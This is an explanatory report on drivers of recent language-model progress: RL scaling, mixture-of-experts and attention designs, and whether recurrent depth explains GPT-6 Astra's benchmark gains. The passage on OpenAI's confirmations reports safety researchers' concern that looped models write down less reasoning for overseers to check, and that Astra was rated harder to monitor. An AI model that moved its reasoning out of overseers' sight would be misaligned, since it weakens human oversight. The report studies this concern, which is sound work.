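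Part of the table doesn't fit the idea of a late arrival as well. Anthropic was already gaining 13 points a year before its bend, close to OpenAI's pace after reasoning models, and it released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. If RL explains the later bend, the cause must be a large increase in the scale of RL, since Anthropic was already using it.

METR's confidence about compute does not rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to RL without its total growing faster. METR could have checked, since it saw the compute spent on each, but as Bot Mutiny notes, the public report has no acceleration figures for individual stages of training. The two readings also overlap, since late RL could be one of the non-AI factors that METR thinks were at work in late 2025. The disagreement would then be about what has kept the pace high since.

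If nostalgebraist is right, the evidence favours scaling in the broad sense, because both companies would have sped up by giving a known method, RL on reasoning, much more compute, though that method was a change of recipe when OpenAI first used it at scale. METR's reading fits scaling less well, because Anthropic would have sped up by finding better algorithms, data or training methods faster while its compute grew at the old rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of compute, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But he notes that many of the new algorithms may work only at larger scales, so steady compute growth could still have been necessary. AI assistance also uses a lot of compute. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, one of the heavier users among the company's researchers was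 consuming about $7,500 of tokens a day by mid-August 2026.

Neither reading requires a new network architecture. METR's reading allows for one, since an AI-assisted researcher might discover a better architecture as easily as a better dataset, but METR has not publicly identified which improvements made the difference.

OpenAI is the better place to look for a second speed-up, because its first came early. Its ECI scores through July 2026 do not clearly show one. But a separate study for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models has been falling much faster since early 2026. Late RL cannot explain this faster fall, because RL comes after pretraining.

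## Have the networks inside the models changed?

A redesigned network could explain the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but OpenAI does not publish its designs. Outsiders can instead study open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters and usually describe the network's design. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and MiniMax.

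The networks have changed a lot in two places, but they are still transformers. Only a small part of the feedforward module now runs for each token, and attention in many models no longer compares every token with every earlier one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes a transformer with several upgrades. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) cites a survey that found only transformers among the top ten models on each major benchmark.

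### Mixture of experts

In the original transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of each feedforward module. A mixture of experts splits the module into many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores every expert. The few with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs. The idea is older than the transformer, but by Dubach's count over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 use it.

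Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), it runs only 16 of its 896 experts for each token and so uses about 104 billion parameters. Using all 2.8 trillion would take roughly 27 times as much calculation.

This design reduces calculation but not memory, since the computer still has to hold every expert. Moonshot's launch post, Kimi (2026), recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for K3. Chips that hold different experts must also exchange data constantly, and if the router favours a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle.

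DeepSeek's results suggest that a mixture of experts can improve a model as well as reduce the computation it needs. V4-Flash uses only 13 billion parameters per token, fewer than the older V3.2, yet its base model beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. But V4-Flash also has a new attention mechanism and was trained with a new optimizer on 32 trillion tokens of text, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the mixture of experts.

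### What a long task costs

The computation and memory that attention needs depend on how the network sets the weights. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with each earlier token's key to get the weights, then uses them to average the values. It keeps the earlier keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them.

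If an agent makes 200 tool calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to its history, the history grows to 200,000 tokens. Full attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, 100,000 on average, so it makes about 200,000 × 100,000 = 2 × 10¹⁰ comparisons in each layer. If each token attended to at most 2,048 earlier ones, the total would be about 4.1 × 10⁸, or 49 times fewer.

Memory use also grows with context length. Dubach estimates that the KV cache of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 320 GB for a million tokens. At that rate, our agent's 200,000 tokens would take about 64 GB.

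### Shrinking the cache

The mildest fix is to store less per token. Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, and each copy is called a head. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, 48 query heads in MiniMax's M2 share eight sets of keys and values, so the cache is a sixth of the size it would be if each head had its own. DeepSeek's latent attention instead stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values. Both methods save memory, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the sequence length.

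In some layers, DeepSeek-V4 also uses learned weights to combine the entries for every few consecutive tokens into one. In others, it merges much longer runs. It leaves recent tokens uncompressed because they usually matter most for predicting the next word.

At a million tokens, the V4 cache is about 2% of the size that a common form of attention would need. V4-Pro, the larger model, needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 does, and 10% of the cache. DeepSeek presents these as reductions in computation and memory, not as a gain in quality from the attention itself. Merging entries could also lose details an agent needs, such as the exact name of a file it read 100,000 tokens earlier.

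### Sparse attention

Sparse attention runs ordinary attention on only the earlier tokens that look relevant. A small index network quickly scores each earlier token and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a version that selects whole blocks of tokens. MiniMax's M3 uses it in 57 of 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

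The 49-fold saving in our example is an upper limit, because the index still has to score the whole history. If a quick score takes 1% as much computation as a full comparison, the saving falls to about 33-fold. DeepSeek-V4 and Alibaba's Qwen Sparse Attention reduce the scoring computation by compressing the history first.

MiniMax's own figures, reproduced in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), show a million-token prompt processed 9.7 times faster and new tokens generated 15.6 times faster. These figures measure speed and don't show that the model gives better answers.

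Sparse attention's index may miss something important. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a single layer of sparse attention is weaker than a single layer of full attention on a toy problem called 2-Sum. Real networks stack dozens of layers, so the proof doesn't establish how much a working model loses.

### Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

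Linear attention doesn't store the earlier tokens at all. It keeps a table of numbers, the state, which stays the same size however long the text gets. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 both use versions that update the state S in two steps:

S′ = g × S

new S = S′ + β × k × (v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ

Here k is the new token's key, v is its value, g makes old content fade, and β sets how strongly the new token changes the state. S′ᵀk is the value the state currently returns for that key, so the bracket is the error in the stored value.

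Suppose, to simplify, that one key stands for "number of failing tests" and the state returns 3 for it. The agent repairs the code, and the next test run gives 0, so the error is −3. With β = 1 and no fading, the state now returns 0. An older form of linear attention that only added each new value to the state would still return 3.

Each head in Qwen3.5's linear layers has a state of 128 × 128 numbers, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). A full-attention head that stored a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each token would take up the same space after 64 tokens and about 3,000 times as much after 200,000.

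Linear attention keeps a small, fixed-size state, which can't hold everything in the text. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that it matches ordinary attention on most tasks but does worse at retrieving specific items from the text. Developers therefore mix the two. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, one full-attention layer follows every three linear layers, so 15 of its 60 layers use full attention (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). Other developers combine full attention with state-space layers such as Mamba, which also carry a fixed-size state. The Jamba models have one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers.

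*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Moonshot, has the best public comparison of a hybrid with full attention. It compares three 48-billion-parameter models trained on the same text with the same recipe. One used full attention in every layer. The other two had three linear layers for each full one, and one of them used Kimi Delta Attention for its linear layers, in which different parts of the state fade at different speeds.

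| Attention | MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | Average of long-context tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 47.2 | 52.2 |
| Hybrid with older linear layers (Gated DeltaNet) | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention | 51.0 | 54.5 |

The older hybrid did worse than full attention on long texts, where a hybrid is supposed to be most useful, but the newer one did better on both measures.

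The hybrid also did better than full attention in smaller training runs with the same FLOP budget. *Kimi Linear* reports a perplexity of 5.65 for the hybrid and 5.77 for full attention, a difference of about 0.02 in pretraining loss. (A perplexity of 5.65 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 5.65 equally likely ones.) With fifteen linear layers for each full one, perplexity rose to 5.82, worse than with full attention alone.

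*Every Attention Matters* also found that hybrids reached a lower loss than full attention at the same training compute. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a separate team replaced the older linear layers with Moonshot's in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Loss fell by about 0.02 and mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 points. Linear attention is the clearest case of a new attention design that improves results and saves money, though the improvement is small.

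MiniMax's return to full attention is a reason for caution. The company's early hybrid of linear and full attention looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the day. But Sun, M2's head of pretraining, reports in a 2025 post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, that the hybrid had clear deficits at a larger scale in reasoning that connects several facts. MiniMax also tried limiting some attention to a window of recent tokens, but performance fell as the context grew, which Sun calls "unacceptable in agentic scenarios". M2 therefore uses full attention in all 62 layers.

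None of the tests in the Kimi Linear comparison was a long agent task, so they can't rule out the problem Sun describes. Kimi K3 is better evidence because it uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and does well on agent benchmarks. But Moonshot has no full-attention version of K3 to compare it with.

### Connections between layers

DeepSeek and Moonshot have also changed how layers pass on their results. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that the next layer takes as input. DeepSeek-V4 carries several such totals in parallel and restricts how they mix, which keeps the values from growing out of control during training. In Moonshot's K3, each layer can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. These changes are meant to improve learning and do little to reduce the computation needed for long texts.

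Moonshot estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as K2, which it released about a year earlier, in 2025. It attributes the gain to the new network, the training recipe and better data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Even if the new network accounted for the whole gain, it would have added less than the industry's usual yearly growth in training compute, which is three- to fourfold.

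### Is cheaper context what made agents possible?

One could argue that greater efficiency is the architectural shift. DeepSeek makes a version of this argument, saying that attention's compute grows quadratically with context length, which limits long reasoning and agent tasks, and that V4 removes much of that limit. Using less compute for long contexts also helps in training, because RL on agent tasks means running the agent many times. Moonshot trained K3 on agent runs of up to a million tokens.

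The effect on price is large, but much of it comes from caching, an older technique. Our agent's scaffold resends the whole history at each of its 200 calls, which adds up to 20.1 million input tokens. At K3's launch price of $3 per million, these would cost about $60. Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million for cached text, which lowers the input cost to about $6.60. Moonshot says its linear attention helps it offer these prices. But caching also works with conventional attention, and Sun lists it among the things that are harder to do with linear attention.

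Models with conventional attention also work as agents. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes one, M2, which MiniMax built for coding and agent tasks. Its context window of 196,608 tokens is slightly too short for our example, so the scaffold would have to compact the history.

A longer window doesn't always help. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, K3 scored 90.4 with its full million-token window and 91.2 when the scaffold summarised the history at 300,000 tokens, according to Kimi's notes on the model.

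The main open-weight designs now differ more from one another than they did in 2024:

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Full, with a compressed cache |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion (10 billion) | Full in all 62 layers |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 397 billion (17 billion) | Linear in 45 layers, full in 15 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion (23 billion) | Sparse in 57 of 60 layers |
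| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Compressed, and sparse in some layers |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Linear in 69 layers, full in 24 |

These differences don't closely match differences in agent performance. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting is on par with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, two other open models, on public agent benchmarks. K2.6 belongs to the generation before Moonshot adopted linear attention. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size, data and training, but it gives no sign that V4's attention made it a better agent than the other two.

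V4-Flash and V4-Pro share a design and were trained on almost the same amount of text, but Pro has more than five times as many parameters. Flash matches Pro on several agent benchmarks but trails it on the hardest tasks, so size seems to matter most when the work is difficult.

The other comparison also holds size fixed. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has the same base model as its predecessor, V2.5, but was trained with much more RL. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it was the top open model on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. That put it ahead of K3, which had been third among all models, open or closed, in July, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Moonshot has since released a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaomi's network differs from the 2017 design in that it limits some of its attention to recent tokens,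 but the gain from V2.5 to V2.6 needed no change to the network.

### What closed laboratories have not disclosed

The developers of the leading US models keep the weights private (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how many parameters their best models have, how many of them each token uses, or the type of attention. Outsiders can't reliably work this out without the weights.

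The gap makes it hard to tell whether models with similar scores have similar networks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, K3 scored 88.3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. K3 was a few points behind both on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Anthropic and OpenAI could have reached their scores with networks quite different from K3's.

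Competitors can't easily guess a model's structure either. Sun writes that MiniMax was "pretty surprised" by the structure of gpt-oss when OpenAI released the model's weights in 2025. The most specific public information about the networks in OpenAI's current models is the report that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth.

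## Did recurrent depth produce the jump in GPT-6 Astra?

Recurrent depth means running some of a network's layers more than once for each token. On 1 September 2026 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model this way. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored far above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several benchmarks. This makes recurrent depth the strongest recent candidate for an architectural change that produced a jump in capability, but the public evidence doesn't show that it caused Astra's gains. The benefit was modest in most experiments on smaller models, and OpenAI also changed how it trained Astra.

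### How a looped transformer works

In an ordinary transformer, each token's numbers pass through the layers once, and every layer has its own parameters. A looped transformer, as engineers call a network with recurrent depth, feeds the output of a group of layers back into the start of that group, and the same parameters process it again. Raschka explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 with about 3 billion parameters:

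1. Each token's numbers pass through 22 layers, each with its own parameters.
2. The result goes back to layer 1 and passes through the same 22 layers again.
3. The network uses the final result to predict the next token.

The loop in a looped transformer runs through the depth of the network. The model reprocesses the same token and still relies on attention for information from other tokens, whereas older recurrent neural networks carried a state from one word to the next.

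*LoopCD* (2026) gives a general notation. A network has p ordinary layers at the start, k layers that run d times, and l ordinary layers at the end, so that

stored layers = p + k + l

computed layers = p + k × d + l

Nanbeige has no ordinary layers outside the loop, so it stores 22 layers and computes 44. Compare k layers that run L times with k × L separate layers of the same size:

| | k layers run L times | k × L separate layers |
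|---|---|---|
| Parameters to store | k layers' worth | k × L layers' worth |
| Calculation per token | k × L layers' worth | k × L layers' worth |
| KV cache | k × L layers' worth | k × L layers' worth |

Looping saves parameters and almost nothing else. By Raschka's figures, about a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, which leaves about 2.25 billion in its 22 layers. A version with 44 separate layers would need 4.5 billion parameters for the layers and 5.25 billion in total, so looping makes the model about 43% smaller.

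Reusing parameters doesn't reduce computation, because a layer takes as much work to run with reused parameters as with its own. Training takes no less work either, because gradients have to be computed through both passes. The key-value cache stays the same size because each layer receives different inputs on its second pass and so produces different keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved its size but made the model worse.

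*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares networks of equal width that all compute 20 layers, four of them outside the loop. Networks that run the loop 2, 4 and 8 times store about 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters as the network without a loop. Before each pass, a small extra step mixes the original input back in. By the paper's parameter counts, a layer of width w has 12w² parameters and the mixing step has 2w², so the network that runs the loop eight times does about 7% more calculation than the one without a loop.

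### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

The idea is nearly as old as the transformer. The Universal Transformer, from 2018, ran a single layer repeatedly, and in one version a small trained function gave each token a stopping probability after each pass. A token stopped once its probabilities added up to more than a threshold, so easy tokens could stop after a pass or two while harder ones continued.

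*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, a 2025 Google paper, reported that k layers looped L times performed nearly as well as k × L separate layers on many reasoning tasks, according to *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. The paper's networks had four layers looped up to 12 times, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of computed layers, according to an AI-written research summary in a September 2026 LessWrong post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* Each doubling of the loops therefore raised accuracy by about the same amount but doubled the computation.

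Geiping and colleagues went further in the same year with Huginn, a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two ordinary layers, a loop of four, and two more ordinary layers. The loop receives the output of the first two layers again at the start of each pass. The number of passes varied at random during training so that the model could run with different amounts of computation. Users can choose 8, 32 or 64 passes, or let the model stop when another pass barely changes its prediction for the next token.

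Raschka reports that the gain from extra passes depended on the task. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short description, levelled off after about eight passes, while scores on school-level mathematics problems and short programming exercises kept improving. *Beyond Parameters*, another 2025 paper Raschka describes, helps to explain the difference by testing memory and reasoning separately. With the number of parameters fixed, looping barely changed how much a network could memorise, but it improved results on multi-step mathematics problems. An extra pass can use the results of earlier passes, but it adds no parameters for storing facts.

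ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, used a larger stack in its Ouro models. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times. A learned gate can pick the output of an earlier pass, but Raschka notes that the released code computes all four passes before choosing, so picking an earlier one saves no computation.

| Model | Stored layers | Passes through the loop | Computed layers |
|---|---|---|---|
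| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Huginn (3.5B) | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because a third improved the model too little to justify the extra calculation. More passes also slowed training and made it less stable. The developers found that training with the loop from the start worked better than adding it to a finished model.

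### Does looping help at an equal budget?

A looped model should beat an unlooped one with the same number of parameters, since it does more calculation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) found this on all 12 of its benchmarks. Its 1.4-billion-parameter looped model beat an unlooped model of the same size, trained on the same data, by 14 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 22 points on DROP, a reading test.

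Comparing models that use equal compute is more useful for understanding what drives progress. In *Closing the Loop*, a looped model came close to an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters, about three times its size, on reasoning and reading when both used the same inference compute. The looped model needed less memory but took 1.4 times as much compute to train.

Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, tries to use computation only where it helps. A small router assigns each token one, two or three passes through a loop, based on the token's context. In tests at several model sizes described by Raschka, the ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. Larger versions of Mixture-of-Recursions caught up and often did better on small training budgets, but on the largest budget several of the designs were very close. Testing only the smallest model would have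 suggested that routing tokens through a loop didn't help.

The closest public test to a frontier model is *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper. Its networks use a mixture of experts, as most frontier models do, and run the middle half of their layers twice. To keep the looped models roughly equal to ordinary ones, *SMELT* narrows each layer to offset the extra compute per token, adds experts to restore the parameter count, and adjusts attention to keep the cache size similar. In networks of up to 54 billion parameters, the fitted curves show looped models reaching the same loss with 6.8–18% less training compute.

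Saving 6.8–18% of compute is equivalent to having 1.07 to 1.22 times as much. Frontier training compute has been growing three- to fourfold a year, so this kind of looping would match roughly three weeks to two months of ordinary growth. But the saving was measured by loss, and the experiments on memory and reasoning suggest that looping might help more on tasks with many steps than the loss measurements indicate.

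*Looped Transformers*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that the value of sharing parameters depends on which resource is scarce and which metric one uses. It adds that cutting the number of passes often doesn't produce a practical saving. This complicates a common account of why OpenAI would want the method. Kahn wrote that looping reduces the computing power each prompt needs. That can be true if a looped model replaces a larger one or writes fewer reasoning tokens, but the loop itself only adds calculation.

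### What OpenAI has confirmed

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that *The Information* relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to the LessWrong post, *The Information*'s article also compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn's and said that OpenAI was limiting its use. The news alarmed safety researchers because a model that computes more before each token may write down less reasoning for people to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra as harder to monitor than Sol.

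Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the same day that the depth of the computation in its frontier models, Astra included, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not mention loops, but Hashim points out that he also did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to the same statement. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design, which would amount to confirming that it used one. A week after the release, Raschka still called the story unconfirmed but thought it highly likely to be true.

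Pachocki's limit allows several designs. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's layer count, but *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) puts all frontier models near 100 layers, about the same as GPT-3 six years earlier. If GPT-4 was typical, Astra could compute up to about 200 layers per token. That could be 100 layers run twice or 50 run four times. Huginn, at 32 passes, would also fit under the limit, and so, as Raschka notes, would an ordinary network with twice as many layers and no loop. The LessWrong post's guess is three or four passes.

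### How large was the jump?

OpenAI's release post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with Sol on dozens of tests. The gains were very uneven:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific command-line tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering of software) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
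| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

On OSWorld 2.0, time per task fell more than the score rose. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes, compared with about 75 for Sol. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of task, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

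The ARC-AGI-3 result is the most dramatic, and part of it came from the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small games without instructions and scores how efficiently it works out what to do, compared with people. Sol scored 7.8% in the benchmark's official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the history grew too long. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% in a scaffold that kept the reasoning and summarised old history. Astra scored 99.9% in a scaffold with those features.

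ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in its standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Going from Sol to Astra in the standard scaffold added about 55 points, and the better scaffold added another 37. The split changes if the scaffold is improved first. If the two settings also raised Sol's score 2.9-fold on the private games, Sol would have scored about 22.5%, so the scaffold would account for about 15 points and the new model for about 77. Either way, the new model accounts for most of the jump, which supports ARC Prize's description of Astra as a step-function change in capability.

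### What else could explain it

A model can improve without a better network. OpenAI's release post credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment (training a model to act as its developers and users intend) together. It also mentions targeted training for professional tasks and an update to the Codex scaffold that speeds up computer use, but it doesn't mention recurrent depth.

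The pattern of gains fits this account at least as well as it fits looping. Published experiments suggest that a loop should help with problems that need many steps and do little for stored knowledge. Some of Astra's results match this, including the rise on FrontierMath and the flat score on LifeSciBench. But software engineering also takes many steps, and the DeepSWE score barely moved. Two of the larger gains were in perception, which none of the looping experiments tested. They came on ScreenSpot-Pro and on a test of converting printed string quartets into musical notation, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1.

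More practice would be a simpler explanation for the computer-use results. Raschka cites reporting that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for RL, to give models real software to operate. In this training, the model works from screenshots and outputs clicks and keystrokes, and a grader scores the outcome. A translation of Raschka's article by the Chinese finance site 华尔街见闻 also cites Nvidia's chief executive as saying that OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Without knowing how long the run lasted, we can't calculate the total compute or compare it with Sol's.

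Supporters of the looping explanation can also point out that Astra matches Sol's accuracy with shorter chains of thought, as one would expect if some of its reasoning had moved inside the network. Raschka answers that stronger models generally write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in Sol's family, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and that gap can be explained without a new architecture. Shorter reasoning is therefore weak evidence for a loop, though a loop remains possible.

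Astra also continues to depend on written reasoning. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, its score rose with each increase in reasoning effort from low, at 17.5%, to maximum, at 62.7%. (With reasoning turned off it scored 35.2%, oddly better than at low effort.)

The best public evidence for a change inside the network comes from a test in which models couldn't reason in writing. *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post, measured the horizons of OpenAI's models, meaning the length of problem each solves half the time, with no reasoning tokens. Astra's horizon was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. The author argues that such a gap makes depth, as OpenAI counts it, a poor guide to how much a model can work out before it writes anything.

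The numbers may also be roughly consistent with Pachocki's statement. The earlier LessWrong post cites research on open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled this kind of horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would lengthen it about sixfold, close to the gap between Astra and GPT-4. The estimate is shaky, because the models differed in other ways too, and repeated layers probably add less than new ones. It would also apply to a deeper network without a loop, and training improved in the three years between GPT-4 and Astra. So the test gives some reason to think that Astra does more per token than Sol, but it doesn't show how.

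OpenAI has published no ablation that separates these causes, and the faster fall in its pretraining loss since early 2026 isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

The remaining possibility is that looping helps much more at OpenAI's scale than in published experiments. Vegesna and Dahal found that increasing a network's effective depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP. By extending that trend across a millionfold increase in compute, they project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the projection held and looping gave the full benefit of extra depth, the gain would equal about eleven months of the industry's usual growth in training compute.

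## How much past progress came from compute, data and network design?

The value of a design like recurrent depth can be measured in months of compute growth, and researchers have measured older improvements in much the same way. In small experiments covering 2019 to 2025, better data saved more compute than better model recipes did. Over a longer period, the switch to the transformer outweighs all other changes in network design, and its benefit grows with training compute. These results cover only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning (RL) that helped turn base models into agents.

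### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new recipe is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match its performance. If the old recipe needs 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a given score and the new one needs 10¹⁹, the gain is threefold. This measure expresses the effects of better designs, better data and extra chips in the same unit. A laboratory that becomes three times as efficient in a year and also quadruples its compute has, in effect, 12 times as much compute as before.

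Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 study that better algorithms gave language models a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over a decade.

Studies that separate the effects of compute and algorithms estimate how much improvement the growth in compute explains and credit the rest to algorithms. The algorithms' share therefore includes everything else that changed. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) looked at professionals using language models for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It credits 56% of the time saved by newer models to compute and 44% to algorithms, but the 44% includes users getting better at working with the models.

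### Data against recipes, 2019 to 2025

Researchers can avoid relying on the remainder by training the models themselves, as Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han did in an experiment published in September 2026. They used seven yearly model recipes and seven yearly text corpora. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and add newer optimizers, newer ways to encode word order and more stable training. The first corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web, from which a trained classifier chose the pages most likely to improve a model.

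Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and corpus from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At a given budget, a bigger model has to be trained on less text, so they tried several sizes and kept the one that best balanced the two. They compared models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because prediction errors aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

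At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain, or about 51% a year for data and 24% a year for recipes. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, by Beren Millidge, had proposed a similar experiment a year earlier and predicted that data would matter more. It cites Alibaba's Qwen3, which does far better than Meta's Llama 2 with almost the same network and training setup.

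The two gains overlap. Multiplied together they would come to 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both, the gain was 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Their finding that recipe and data hardly interact concerned benchmark scores at a single budget, so it may not conflict with this result. The two findings may differ because a model with both improvements needs very little compute to match the 2019 model, and some recipe improvements help less at that scale.

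The results are also noisy. Patel and Han trained each model on the compute curves at least three times, but trained each combination in their full grid of recipes and corpora only once. They think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars, because small models are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, only some of which they could tune. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a corpus that includes patents, computer code and medical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a coding test.

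The starting date also biases the result towards data. The transformer had already replaced older networks by 2019, so the experiment leaves out the biggest design change in the history of language models.

### The switch to the transformer

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT included that change in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training small models with old and new components and measuring the difference.

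The experiments started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. A newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain, a newer way to encode word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and the modern optimizer gave a 1.67-fold gain over a much older one. Changing the type and position of normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave a gain of up to 1.87-fold. The common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

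These gains overlapped too. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured efficiency of a modern transformer was 1.33 times that of one with four early components restored. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

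All the tested changes together, including the switch from older networks, came to 7.9-fold at this size. Adding generous published estimates for what the team did not test raised the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000-fold.

The older networks are called LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the pretraining loss, L, of each:

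L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant for each type of network, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so halving the removable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM.

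The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with compute, nearly doubling each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. It was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at the harder target of 4.4. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

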